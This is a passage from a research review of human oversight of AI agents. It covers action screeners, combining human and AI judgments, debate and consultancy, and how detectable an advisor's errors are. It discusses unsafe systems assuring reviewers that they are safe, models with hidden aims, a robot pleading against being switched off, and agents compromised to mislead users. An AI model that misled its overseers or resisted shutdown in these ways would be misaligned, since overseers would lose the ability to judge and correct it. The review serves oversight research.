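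The screener made no errors in its part, but the 44 people who worked with it blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for the 34 people who ruled on all 18 actions. This difference may be due to chance, since its margin of error is at least 8 percentage points. Still, people showed no sign of becoming stricter when they had fewer decisions to make. Those with the screener approved six of the seven overreaching actions at a higher rate than those without it, although they spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8. The screener saved them an average of 22 seconds overall and did not obviously hinder the task, since 96.9% of required actions went ahead, compared with 94.1% without it.

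Seven of the ten prompts from the screener concerned overreaching actions, compared with seven of the 18 prompts for people who ruled on every action. Anyone who knew this should have been more suspicious of each of the screener's prompts, but the prompts described the actions in the same words in both conditions. Telling users why the screener referred an action might help, but it would turn the screener into an advisor, so an experimenter would need to test it as a separate condition.

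Yan had a third group write standing rules for the agent in advance. The share of overreach this group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action individually (95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1). Of the group's 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask each time, and people then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. Yan assigned later recruits only to this group, which weakens the randomisation, but the gap was similar when those recruits were excluded.

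Yan recorded the screener's decisions before the study, so they were the same for everyone. If the model had made new decisions for each person, some users would have faced more overreaching actions than others, and this chance variation would have made the comparison less precise. Recording the decisions also lets another researcher repeat the experiment exactly.

However, a single recording hides how much the model's decisions vary. When Yan had the same model classify ten difficult software tools ten times each, five of them received different action labels from one run to another. This particular recording also contained no misses. For a screener like Yan's, the protection against overreach is

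share blocked = share referred to the user × share the user refuses when asked

In Yan's study, the screener referred all overreaching actions to users, so the result depended entirely on the users. If it had referred only 80% and users had been equally strict, they would have blocked 43% of all overreaching actions. Users might also become less strict if they assume that the screener has already removed the dangerous actions. To test this, an experimenter could randomly assign users to several fixed screeners with different miss rates.

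### Keeping the judgments separate

People who receive an AI's verdict often fail to work out when it is wrong. An organisation can avoid this by collecting the person's judgment and the AI's separately and combining them by a rule. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested one such rule, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides.

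If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability m, and all errors are independent,

accuracy of the tree = h × m + h × (1 − m) × h + (1 − h) × m × h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time and needs a second person in 38% of cases.

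Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice using more than 41,000 existing human judgments, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and recognising faked videos. They paired the recorded answers of people who had judged the same case unaided, rather than running the tree with live participants. The tree was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points across the pooled data (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Its true positive rate (for example, the share of cancers found) was higher in all ten, and its true negative rate was higher in half.

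The result came from how each arrangement settled disagreements. When the AI was right and the advised person had first disagreed, the person switched in 34% of cases, while the second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71%. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases, while the second person rejected the AI's answer in 47%. The tree gained about 10 points of accuracy on cases the AI got right and lost about 12 on cases it got wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. This is a reason for caution in safety decisions, since an AI that is accurate overall may still be wrong on most of the dangerous cases.

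People in these data sets took too little advice, while the nurses in the Ohio State study followed bad predictions. The procedure may partly explain the difference. In the data on faked videos, for example, people answered before they saw the AI's answer, and may have been reluctant to change their minds. The comparison with the tree could turn out differently if people saw the advice alongside the evidence. The tree also uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases across the data sets, so part of its advantage may come from the extra human judgment. A fairer test would give advised people a second reviewer equally often.

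Safety decisions may also need a different rule for disagreements. Suppose people miss 30% of unsafe cases, the AI misses 20%, each refuses 10% of safe cases, and their errors are independent. If a miss counts as 10 units of harm and a needless refusal counts as 1, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Unsafe cases approved | Safe cases refused | Loss per case if half are unsafe | Loss per case if 1% are unsafe |
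|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 30% | 10% | 1.55 | 0.13 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 17.4% | 2.8% | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Refuse if the person or the AI refuses | 6% | 19% | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Refusing whenever either the human or the AI objects works best when danger is common, and the tree works best when danger is rare. Both rules would miss more unsafe cases if the human and the AI made the same errors, so an experimenter should calculate the results from recorded judgments rather than assume the errors are independent. If the two judgments are recorded separately, the same data can test any number of rules without new participants.

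Another rule is to accept the AI's answer when its confidence is high and ask people otherwise. Jain and colleagues raised accuracy on the full set of sentences from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3% by using a majority vote of unaided raters for the 280 low-confidence sentences. With raters who saw the AI's quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%. They chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, which tends to overstate the improvement. Some of the raters who saw quotations had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of their advantage over the unaided raters.

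The rule did less well when Shi and colleagues tried versions of it on their oversight questions. Unaided human votes were correct on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%, but choosing the right source on each question would have given 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human answers, even the best-performing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better single source.

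The models' confidence did not predict their mistakes well enough. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A rule that sends people only the cases where the AI's confidence is low also never sends them the cases where the AI is confidently wrong, even if they would have recognised the danger.

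## Advice from the system being evaluated

Agents tend to explain their own requests, which means many users hear from the system being evaluated even if nobody planned it. How much weight they should give its advice depends on the system's information, its incentives, and the cases in which it is wrong.

The system's main advantage is what it knows about its own earlier steps. If an outside AI can read the log, this advantage is limited to what the log leaves out, which a reviewer can't confirm. The system may not even be able to say why it chose a command. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a model's explanation can sound plausible without describing the process that produced its answer.

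The system may also have a stake in the decision, since its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks. Telling the user about this may not help, because disclosing conflicts of interest has had mixed results with human advisors.

The most serious difficulty is that the advice may be wrong exactly when the system is unsafe. An agent that has misread its instructions will sincerely describe a dangerous command as harmless, and one hiding a hostile aim would deliberately say the same. The problem can therefore arise without bad intentions, though not every flaw causes it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to misbehave, and many of them at first admitted it when asked.

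### What an assurance is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. An independent AI advisor rates 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones as "safe". It therefore rates 875 systems as "safe", 20 of them wrongly. A "safe" rating from this advisor lowers the probability that a system is unsafe from 10% to 2.3%.

If each system assesses itself, 95% of the safe systems again say they are safe, but so do 90% of the unsafe ones. Of the 945 systems that say "safe", 90 are unsafe, so that answer lowers the probability that a system is unsafe only from 10% to 9.5%.

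In general, if p is the share of systems that are unsafe, u the share of unsafe systems called safe and s the share of safe systems called safe, then

P(unsafe, given "safe") = p × u / [p × u + (1 − p) × s]

A system's assurance that it is safe is evidence of safety only to the extent that safe systems give that assurance more often than unsafe ones. If both give it equally often, it should not change anyone's judgment of whether the system is safe.

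| Advisor | Probability of danger before advice | After "safe" | After "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent AI | 10% | 2.3% | 64.0% |
| The system itself | 10% | 9.5% | 18.2% |

If approving an unsafe system is ten times as bad as refusing a safe one, a reviewer should refuse any system whose probability of being unsafe is above about 9.1%. Without advice, every system in this example is above that threshold, so the reviewer should refuse them all. A "safe" verdict from the independent AI lowers the probability enough to justify approval, but the same verdict from the system being evaluated does not.

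The same arithmetic applies when the system answers a critic. Suppose the independent AI has said "unsafe", which puts the probability of danger at 64%, and the system replies that it is safe. If the two advisors' errors are independent once we know whether the system is safe, the reply should lower the probability only to 62.7%. An experimenter could show participants the objection and then the reply, and measure how much the reply changes their estimates of the danger. If the average estimate fell from 64% to 40%, participants would be giving the system's assurance far more weight than its record supports.

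### The case for consulting the system

An admission of danger can still be informative. In the example, 55 systems say they are unsafe and 10 of them are right, so an admission raises the probability of danger from 10% to 18.2%. Only 10% of unsafe systems admit the danger, but that is twice the rate at which safe systems wrongly say they are unsafe. If the rate among safe systems were only 1%, an admission would raise the probability to 53%. An experimenter who wants to measure how informative admissions are therefore has to question safe systems too, because a model may report faults it doesn't have if it has learned to be modest or is asked a leading question.

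A system's admission that it is unsafe can improve decisions even when its assurance of safety doesn't. Suppose missing an unsafe system is eight times as bad as needlessly refusing a safe one, so a reviewer should refuse any system whose probability of being unsafe is above 11.1%. Without advice, the reviewer should approve all 1,000 systems, which results in 100 misses and a loss of 800. If the reviewer instead refuses only the systems that say they are unsafe, 90 misses remain and the loss falls to 765, of which 720 comes from the misses and 45 from needless refusals. The improvement is small, but asking takes little effort.

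This argument assumes that reviewers can give almost no weight to the answer "safe". They will hear it 945 times in 1,000, perhaps with a fluent explanation each time. If the explanations make them approve systems they would have refused on the evidence alone, the harm may easily exceed the benefit of a few admissions. We can't settle this by calculation, because it depends on how people respond to such advice.

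A better reason to consult the system is that it may point to evidence the reviewer can check. Zhang and colleagues work out when such evidence is enough. In their method, a person questions an AI about one fixed claim and checks the details it supplies. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails or time runs out, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. In one of their examples, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check exposes it with a probability of at least 1/J, whatever the AI says.

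The protection such checks give depends on the claim. If each check has at least a 50% chance of exposing a false claim regardless of the earlier results, at most about 3.1% of false claims will pass five checks. But if a schedule has 20 requirements and violates only one, five random checks will miss the violation about three times in four. Reviewers can also reject true claims by mistake. A reviewer who carries out each check correctly 97% of the time, and rejects the claim after any mistake, would reject about 14% of true claims over five checks. Zhang and colleagues assume the error rates and tested the method only with AI models in both roles, so we don't know how well people would do.

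The reviewer can apply this method to many claims about actions. If an agent says that a backup exists, the user can open it. If it says that a command deletes only temporary files, the user can inspect a random sample of the files, so that the agent doesn't decide which ones the user sees. A claim such as "I have no hidden goals" is much harder to break down into parts that a reviewer could check, and it may be the claim that matters for release decisions.

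### Consultancy and debate

Experimenters rarely have systems with known flaws that will also give advice about themselves, so they use substitutes. In consultancy, the experimenter assigns an advisor one of two answers, the correct one half the time, and the advisor tries to persuade a judge to accept it. In open consultancy, the advisor chooses which answer to defend. In debate, two advisors, usually copies of one model, argue for opposing answers. Supporters of debate expect the truth to have an advantage because they think it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

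Consultancy began as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Judges answered difficult questions about science fiction stories they couldn't read, relying on human experts who could quote short passages. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 took the expert's role, judges were equally accurate under both methods. In a 2024 experiment that Quanta Magazine describes, AI judges were right 76% of the time when they heard debaters trained to be persuasive, and 54% of the time without a debate.

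A consultant's recommendation gives the judge no evidence about which answer is correct, because the experimenter assigns the consultant's answer at random. The judge has to rely on the consultant's arguments and quotations instead. A recommendation from an evaluated system that says "safe" almost regardless of the truth is nearly as uninformative.

In other ways the likeness is poor:

- The consultant defends an assigned answer. A real system may believe its own advice, and sincere mistakes may sound different from a defence written to order.
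- The question is usually about a story or a fact, not about the advisor. The consultant has no special knowledge of itself to draw on, and the answer makes no difference to what happens to it.
- A consultant argues for either answer equally often. An agent that wants permission nearly always argues for approval, so a judge can learn to expect this.
- The judges in the story experiment couldn't read the source. A safety reviewer usually has a file, though it may be long and incomplete.

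Debate can fail as a safety procedure if both debaters are copies of an unsafe system, because the copy assigned to argue against approval may withhold information it has about the system's flaws. Assigning that role to a different AI avoids this problem, but that AI may not find the flaws.

### Debate compared with an assigned consultant

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two protocols using judges who had strong views. Of the 68 judges, half had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. They decided whether specific claims about the disease were true, first alone and again after three rounds of exchanges with either one or two advisors running on GPT-4o. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

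Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate had a large advantage for judges with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1% after a debate and 56.0% after a consultancy. For sceptical judges, the advantage was 4.7 percentage points, which may be due to chance.

When judges were initially wrong and the single consultant argued for the truth, they ended up with the right answer in 75% of cases. When they were initially right and the consultant argued for the falsehood, they kept the right answer in only 49% of cases, and judges with mainstream views kept it in 40%. The overall rates correspond to a relative AI reliance of 0.75 and a relative self-reliance of 0.49.

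Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) published a similar comparison in October, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, which also included group decisions. They balanced each group so that about half the people began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each person in the debate condition judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect their judgment.

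People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterward, a statistically significant change, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. This is weaker support for debate than the title suggests. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was 8.9 percentage points higher than the consultancy group's, but the reported percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points on that difference.

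Cheaper AI models cannot replace human participants in studies of human safety decisions, because an arrangement that works for one judge can evidently fail for another. When AI judges began without instilled beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the decline may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues found no comparable benefit in most of the settings they tried.

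### Is the assigned consultant an unfair comparison?

Critics of consultancy object that no sensible person would hire an advisor who is told to defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, write that this can make consultancy "artificially weak", because the advisor must defend answers it would not endorse. If real advisors are right 90% of the time, an experiment where they are right only 50% of the time greatly exaggerates the harm of listening to them.

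Michael and colleagues chose the even split because it gives the consultancy judge the same prior odds as the debate judge and because it represents a worst case. If people can't tell true answers from false ones and developers train a model on their approval, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. The even split also provides more cases of wrong advice to study than an advisor who is seldom wrong would.

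Results from Rahman and colleagues let us check how much the split matters. Across their subgroups combined, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges responded the same way to a consultant who was right more often, consultancy would match debate's 70% accuracy once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. At 90%, judges would be right in 79% of sessions, so the objection holds for accuracy.

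It is less convincing for safety decisions, where it matters which advice is wrong. If every system recommends its own approval and 10% are unsafe, the advice is right 90% of the time but wrong about every unsafe system. People who responded as the COVID-19 judges did would approve 63% of the unsafe systems and refuse 16% of the safe ones. If refusing a safe system counts as a loss of 1 and approving an unsafe one as a loss of 10, the average loss would be 0.77 per case. If debate led to the same error rate on safe and unsafe systems, the average loss would be 0.57, even though debate would be less accurate overall.

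These figures are based on how people reacted in a different kind of decision, and people who know that the system always recommends approval would probably discount its advice. The figures still show why experimenters should report results separately for right and wrong advice, so that readers can work out what the same behaviour would lead to if the advisor were right more or less often.

### Advisors who are usually right

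Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, avoided the objection by using the model's own answers. In both studies, participants knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered 75% of the questions correctly. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with an older GPT model. Half of them also read prepared arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It did help when the model's original answer was wrong, although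 the researchers had not planned that analysis.

Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers read all of these conversations. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Catching contradictions may be of little use when a system's false answers are consistent, whether the system is being deceptive or is mistaken.

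The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then did about 20 minutes of online research without other AI systems. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without AI help also reached 73%.

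Doing their own research made people more confident in the AI's answers on average, even when the answers were wrong. This was also true of the later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. They suggest that people who found support for any part of the AI's argument may have become more confident in its conclusion.

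Another explanation is that the available sources were misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so people might have become more confident in the wrong answer even without seeing GPT-4's advice. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by randomly assigning participants to read an argument for one of two opposite answers to the same question. If their own research then makes each group more confident in the answer it read first, misleading sources can't be the whole explanation. Consultancy suits this test because the advisor's position is assigned, although that also makes it a poor imitation of real advice.

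Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have benefited simply by answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't. This strategy helps less as models come to know nearly everything people know, and it offers little protection when the question is whether the model itself is safe.

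The researchers describe a further problem with the evidence-alone condition, which they call an implicit consultancy effect. A reviewer who gets no advice may still know what the system has claimed, or guess what it would say if asked. Someone deciding whether a model is safe will probably assume that it would call itself safe, and may already be inclined to believe it because it is so capable at other tasks. In an experiment, participants given evidence alone should therefore not see the system's self-description elsewhere in the file, and the experimenter should ask them afterwards what they thought the system would have recommended. If the file for a release decision includes results that the system helped to produce, as with Opus 4.6, it may be impossible to remove the system's influence completely.

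### Adding a critic to the system's own case

Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate that doesn't force a debater to defend a false answer. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the model that had produced the solution.

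The critic helped in three of the five model combinations tested. It lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the rejection rate for correct solutions stayed about the same. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked solutions less often after a critic had spoken. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

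This arrangement is attractive for safety decisions because the reviewer hears both the system's explanation and a challenge to it. Experimenters could also add it as a condition, in which the system makes its case and an independent AI replies once. However, all the judges were AI models, and a program could verify the answer to every problem. A human reviewer might check less after hearing from a critic, as some of these judges did. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model as the advisor in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy.

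### When the decision concerns the speaker

A stand-in can't show how people respond when an advisor pleads its own case, but an experiment with a small humanoid robot came closer. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with the robot, which an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 randomly chosen participants not to switch it off and said it was scared. It stayed silent with the other 42.

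Thirteen of the people who heard the robot object left it on, compared with only one of the others, a difference of 28 percentage points with a margin of error of about 14. Among the people who tried to switch the robot off, those who heard the objection waited an average of 10.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for the rest. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike beforehand made no significant difference to the choice. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong.

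Participants in this experiment were free to choose, and leaving the robot on harmed no one, so there was no correct answer to get wrong. The result therefore measures the plea's influence but not whether it led people into error. It also doesn't show that the plea was effective because it came from the robot itself, since no other speaker objected on the robot's behalf.

*Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (Anthropic, 2024) describes an experiment in which people made fictional business decisions, which had correct answers, with help from a model. People whose model was instructed to mislead them most aggressively chose correctly less often but also became more suspicious, while subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. The model had a hidden aim, but the decisions were not about the model, so the experiment did not test advice from the system being evaluated.

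To measure safety errors in the robot experiment, the experimenter would need to give participants a status report and explain beforehand when they should switch the robot off. In half the sessions, the report would show an overheating battery, so leaving the robot on would be a mistake. In the other half, it would show a normal battery and an unfinished task that switching off would ruin. Participants would then hear no plea, a plea from the robot, or the same plea from a second robot in the room. If more people left the overheating robot on after its own plea than after the second robot's, the experimenter could attribute the extra errors to the robot pleading for itself.

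## How detectable the advisor's errors are

Wrong advice does harm only if people accept it, and they are less likely to accept it if they can see what is wrong with it. Detectability is the chance that a decision-maker who has the evidence can tell that a given piece of advice is wrong. The same advisor may look more dangerous in one experiment than in another because its errors are harder to catch, so experimenters need to set detectability deliberately and measure it.

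### Detectability and difficulty

An advisor's error can be subtle even when the case is easy to decide without advice. Suppose an agent asks to send a customer list to an outside firm, though the user has forbidden it to share personal data. Without advice, nearly everyone would refuse. But the advisor argues that the list no longer contains personal data because the agent has removed the names. The file still has dates of birth and full postcodes, which together are enough to identify most people.

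Experimenters should record separately whether participants noticed the advisor's error and whether they decided correctly, because an error can be easy to notice even when the decision is hard. For example, a reviewer might have to decide whether a model that failed some of its safety tests is good enough to release, and well-informed people might disagree. If the advisor writes that the model failed 3 of 40 tests, and the table beside the advice shows 13, anyone can see the error. The reviewer still doesn't know whether to approve the model, because the advisor's recommendation could be right even though the argument for it is wrong.

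How serious an error is doesn't determine how easy it is to detect. One wrong character in a file path can be almost invisible and still erase a company's records, while a misspelled city name is obvious but harmless.

An advisor's overall accuracy is a different quantity again. If people follow all advice except the errors they notice, and decide correctly whenever they notice one, then

share of wrong decisions = share of wrong advice × (1 − detectability)

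An advisor that is wrong in 5% of cases leads people to wrong decisions in 4.5% of cases if they notice 10% of its errors, while one that is wrong in 20% of cases leads them to wrong decisions in 2% of cases if they notice 90% of its errors.

### Ways to vary it

The experimenter can make wrong advice easier or harder to detect by choosing which fact it contradicts. An advisor might claim that a backup exists when the first line of the file shows there is none, or when only entry 214 of a long log shows that the backup failed. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, which had no advisor, volunteers with the full log approved 25% of unsafe actions when the request itself revealed the violation, and 36% when they had to connect the request with earlier steps. That difference may be due to chance.

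How plausible an error looks also affects whether it is detected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which AI agents worked with faulty tools. The agents reported the fault 91% of the time when it was explicit and 59% of the time when the tool returned a wrong but believable value. People may well show a similar difference.

Experimenters can also vary the number of steps needed to check the advice. If participants carry out each step correctly 90% of the time, they will complete a five-step check correctly only 59% of the time. Longer checks also take more time and effort, so fewer people will start them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight of agents as spot-checking rather than full review.

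Skipping a check can be sensible. Suppose accepting wrong advice costs a participant £10, and a check would catch 80% of errors but take four minutes of time worth £9 an hour. If 5% of the advice is wrong, a check saves 40p on average and costs 60p. If 20% is wrong, it saves £1.60 for the same cost. The error rate therefore affects what share of errors people catch. An experimenter who makes half the advice wrong to collect more data on errors may find that participants check much more than they would in ordinary work.

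Fluency and stated confidence are easier to change without altering the facts. The experimenter can present the same false argument in polished or clumsy prose, and add "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure". *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) argues that expressions of uncertainty motivate users to verify a response. But if the advisor expresses doubt only when it is wrong, participants can learn to spot errors from the doubt alone. Experimenters should attach each level of confidence equally often to right and wrong advice, unless they want to study an advisor whose doubts are informative.

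A longer explanation may not help people find an advisor's error, even though it gives them more to check. *Explaining Too Much?* (2026) examined reasoning traces, the text that some models produce before answering. Participants greatly overestimated their performance whatever form of trace they saw. With one model that exposed long intermediate text, people who saw the full trace did worse than people who saw only the answer. The paper links the overestimation to how much the experience appealed to participants, rather than to their trust in the model.

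### Measuring it beforehand

Experimenters need a calibration study to measure how detectable the advisor's errors are, because they can't judge this themselves when they already know where the errors are. Participants in this study, who won't take part in the main experiment, see the evidence and the advice, know that the advice may be wrong, and try to mark any error. Some of the advice should be sound, so that participants can't succeed by objecting to everything.

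The hit rate is the share of wrong advice in which participants mark the actual error, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound advice in which they claim to have found one. Asking participants to locate the error keeps objections made for the wrong reason from counting as hits. If 70% of participants object to a piece of wrong advice and 60% object to its sound counterpart, they can hardly tell the two apart. Experimenters can combine the hit and false alarm rates into d′, which measures how well participants distinguish wrong advice from sound advice.

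The calibration study should also record how long participants take to find each error. If 30% of participants find an error within one minute and 80% within ten, its detectability in the main experiment will depend heavily on the deadline. With 40 people per item, hit rates of 30% and 80% are easy to distinguish because their 95% margins of error are about 14 and 12 percentage points, but hit rates of 50% and 60% are not easy to distinguish.

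Calibration participants know they are looking for errors, so they will probably find more than participants in the main experiment, who also have a decision to make. The calibration figure therefore measures what people can find when they try. To learn what the main participants found without being prompted, the experimenter has to ask them after the last case.

### Planted and natural errors

Experimenters who plant an error know where it is and can show it to every participant, but it may differ from the errors that systems make on their own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to argue for assigned answers. The models made false statements in 94% of conversations in which they defended a false answer and in 7% of those in which they defended a true one. Someone who checked each sentence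 of an argument for a false answer could therefore usually find a false statement.

Natural errors often lie in an assumption or an omission. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology firm use a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed, but none of the three worked out the right answer.

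Natural errors are more likely in hard cases, where the evidence may mislead the person as well as the advisor. Developers also tend to fix errors that are easy to see, so those that remain in a finished product may be unusually hard to detect. Planted errors could be even harder to detect if an expert works to hide them. Experimenters can collect errors from real runs and test them in the same calibration study as the planted ones. If people respond differently to natural and planted errors with the same hit rate, something besides detectability must explain the difference.

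### Displays that speed up checking

A better display might make checking easier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of an agent's finished work, again with 12 people and with errors from real runs. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

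The researchers then built a new display around the checklist and tested it with 12 participants. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study can't rule out a worthwhile gain in accuracy, but an experimenter who measured only speed would have judged the display a success.

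A checklist can also give the false impression that someone has verified the work. In the comparison of the three summaries, the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's own record described it as complete, even if it wasn't, so participants who relied on the tick were relying on the system they were supposed to check. Hossain and colleagues' consequence view avoided this problem by using a separate record of the agent's actual operations.

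### Working with compromised agents

People may miss detectable errors if they have no reason to look for them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online to do everyday and professional tasks with AI agents that the researchers had compromised to mislead users. Each participant did three of the nine tasks on the researchers' platform, HAT-Lab, which include choosing a job candidate and replying to emails. Afterwards, participants answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output and, if so, what.

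The paper gives two figures for how many people noticed, 8.6% and 2.7%, both apparently for the group that saw only a general disclaimer at the start. The 8.6% counts people who answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked about anything unusual. The 2.7% apparently counts only those who also described the cause correctly, though Li and colleagues label it inconsistently.

The 8.6% is probably a share of answers, although the paper describes it as a share of participants. The results list 183 people in this group, and no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but 47 of their 549 answers does. The paper also classifies 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, so more than a quarter seem to have noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

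Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| General disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupted work when output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 24% of people in the disclaimer group said they had noticed the disclaimer. The share who correctly identified the problem was 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert, so the alert did more than make people vaguely suspicious. But the alert appeared only when the output was suspicious, so it showed people where to look as well as interrupting them. An experimenter could separate these effects by also showing alerts at random moments.

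The size of the improvement is uncertain. The study reports no false alarm rate, so some of the people who answered "unsure" may have been no better at telling sound output from misleading output. The paper also gives the three group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so it is unclear how the researchers assigned people to warnings. The evidence that technical experts were more susceptible is weak, because with the disclaimer they noticed something 6.8% of the time and others 9.6%, a difference that may be due to chance.

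The benefit of the alert varied widely by task. The share of participants who noticed something rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for emails. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort needed to check the output, since a letter is easier to check than an itinerary. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and probably only about 20 people did each one with the alert. A direct test would keep the task and the error the same and change only the number of steps needed to check.

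Warnings can also reassure people. Those who missed the problem often reported more trust in AI systems afterwards, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

### What feedback teaches

People who can't detect individual errors might still learn from experience that an advisor is unreliable. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. They wrote 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Before the main experiments, 90 students answered the questions without advice in a norming study. The students averaged 47% accuracy and 64% confidence, and accuracy on individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%.

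The norming study measured how hard the questions were, but not how easily people could see through an argument for the wrong answer. Some wrong answers were almost indefensible. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its ten-day size. The correct answer is day 9, and a model assigned to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions, no model ever gave up. The researchers dropped six of the most troublesome questions from their last experiment. A calibration study of the false arguments could have identified them at the start.

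In each experiment, participants first answered the questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the advisor argued for the correct answer every time ("helpful"), half the time ("mixed") or never ("unhelpful"). In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often people adopted its answer.

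The first experiment had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after every discussion. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, they adopted the advisor's answer 95% of the time when the advisor had been helpful, 80% when mixed and 61% when unhelpful. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The rates were 90%, 88% and 89% respectively, so the advisor's record made no measurable difference.

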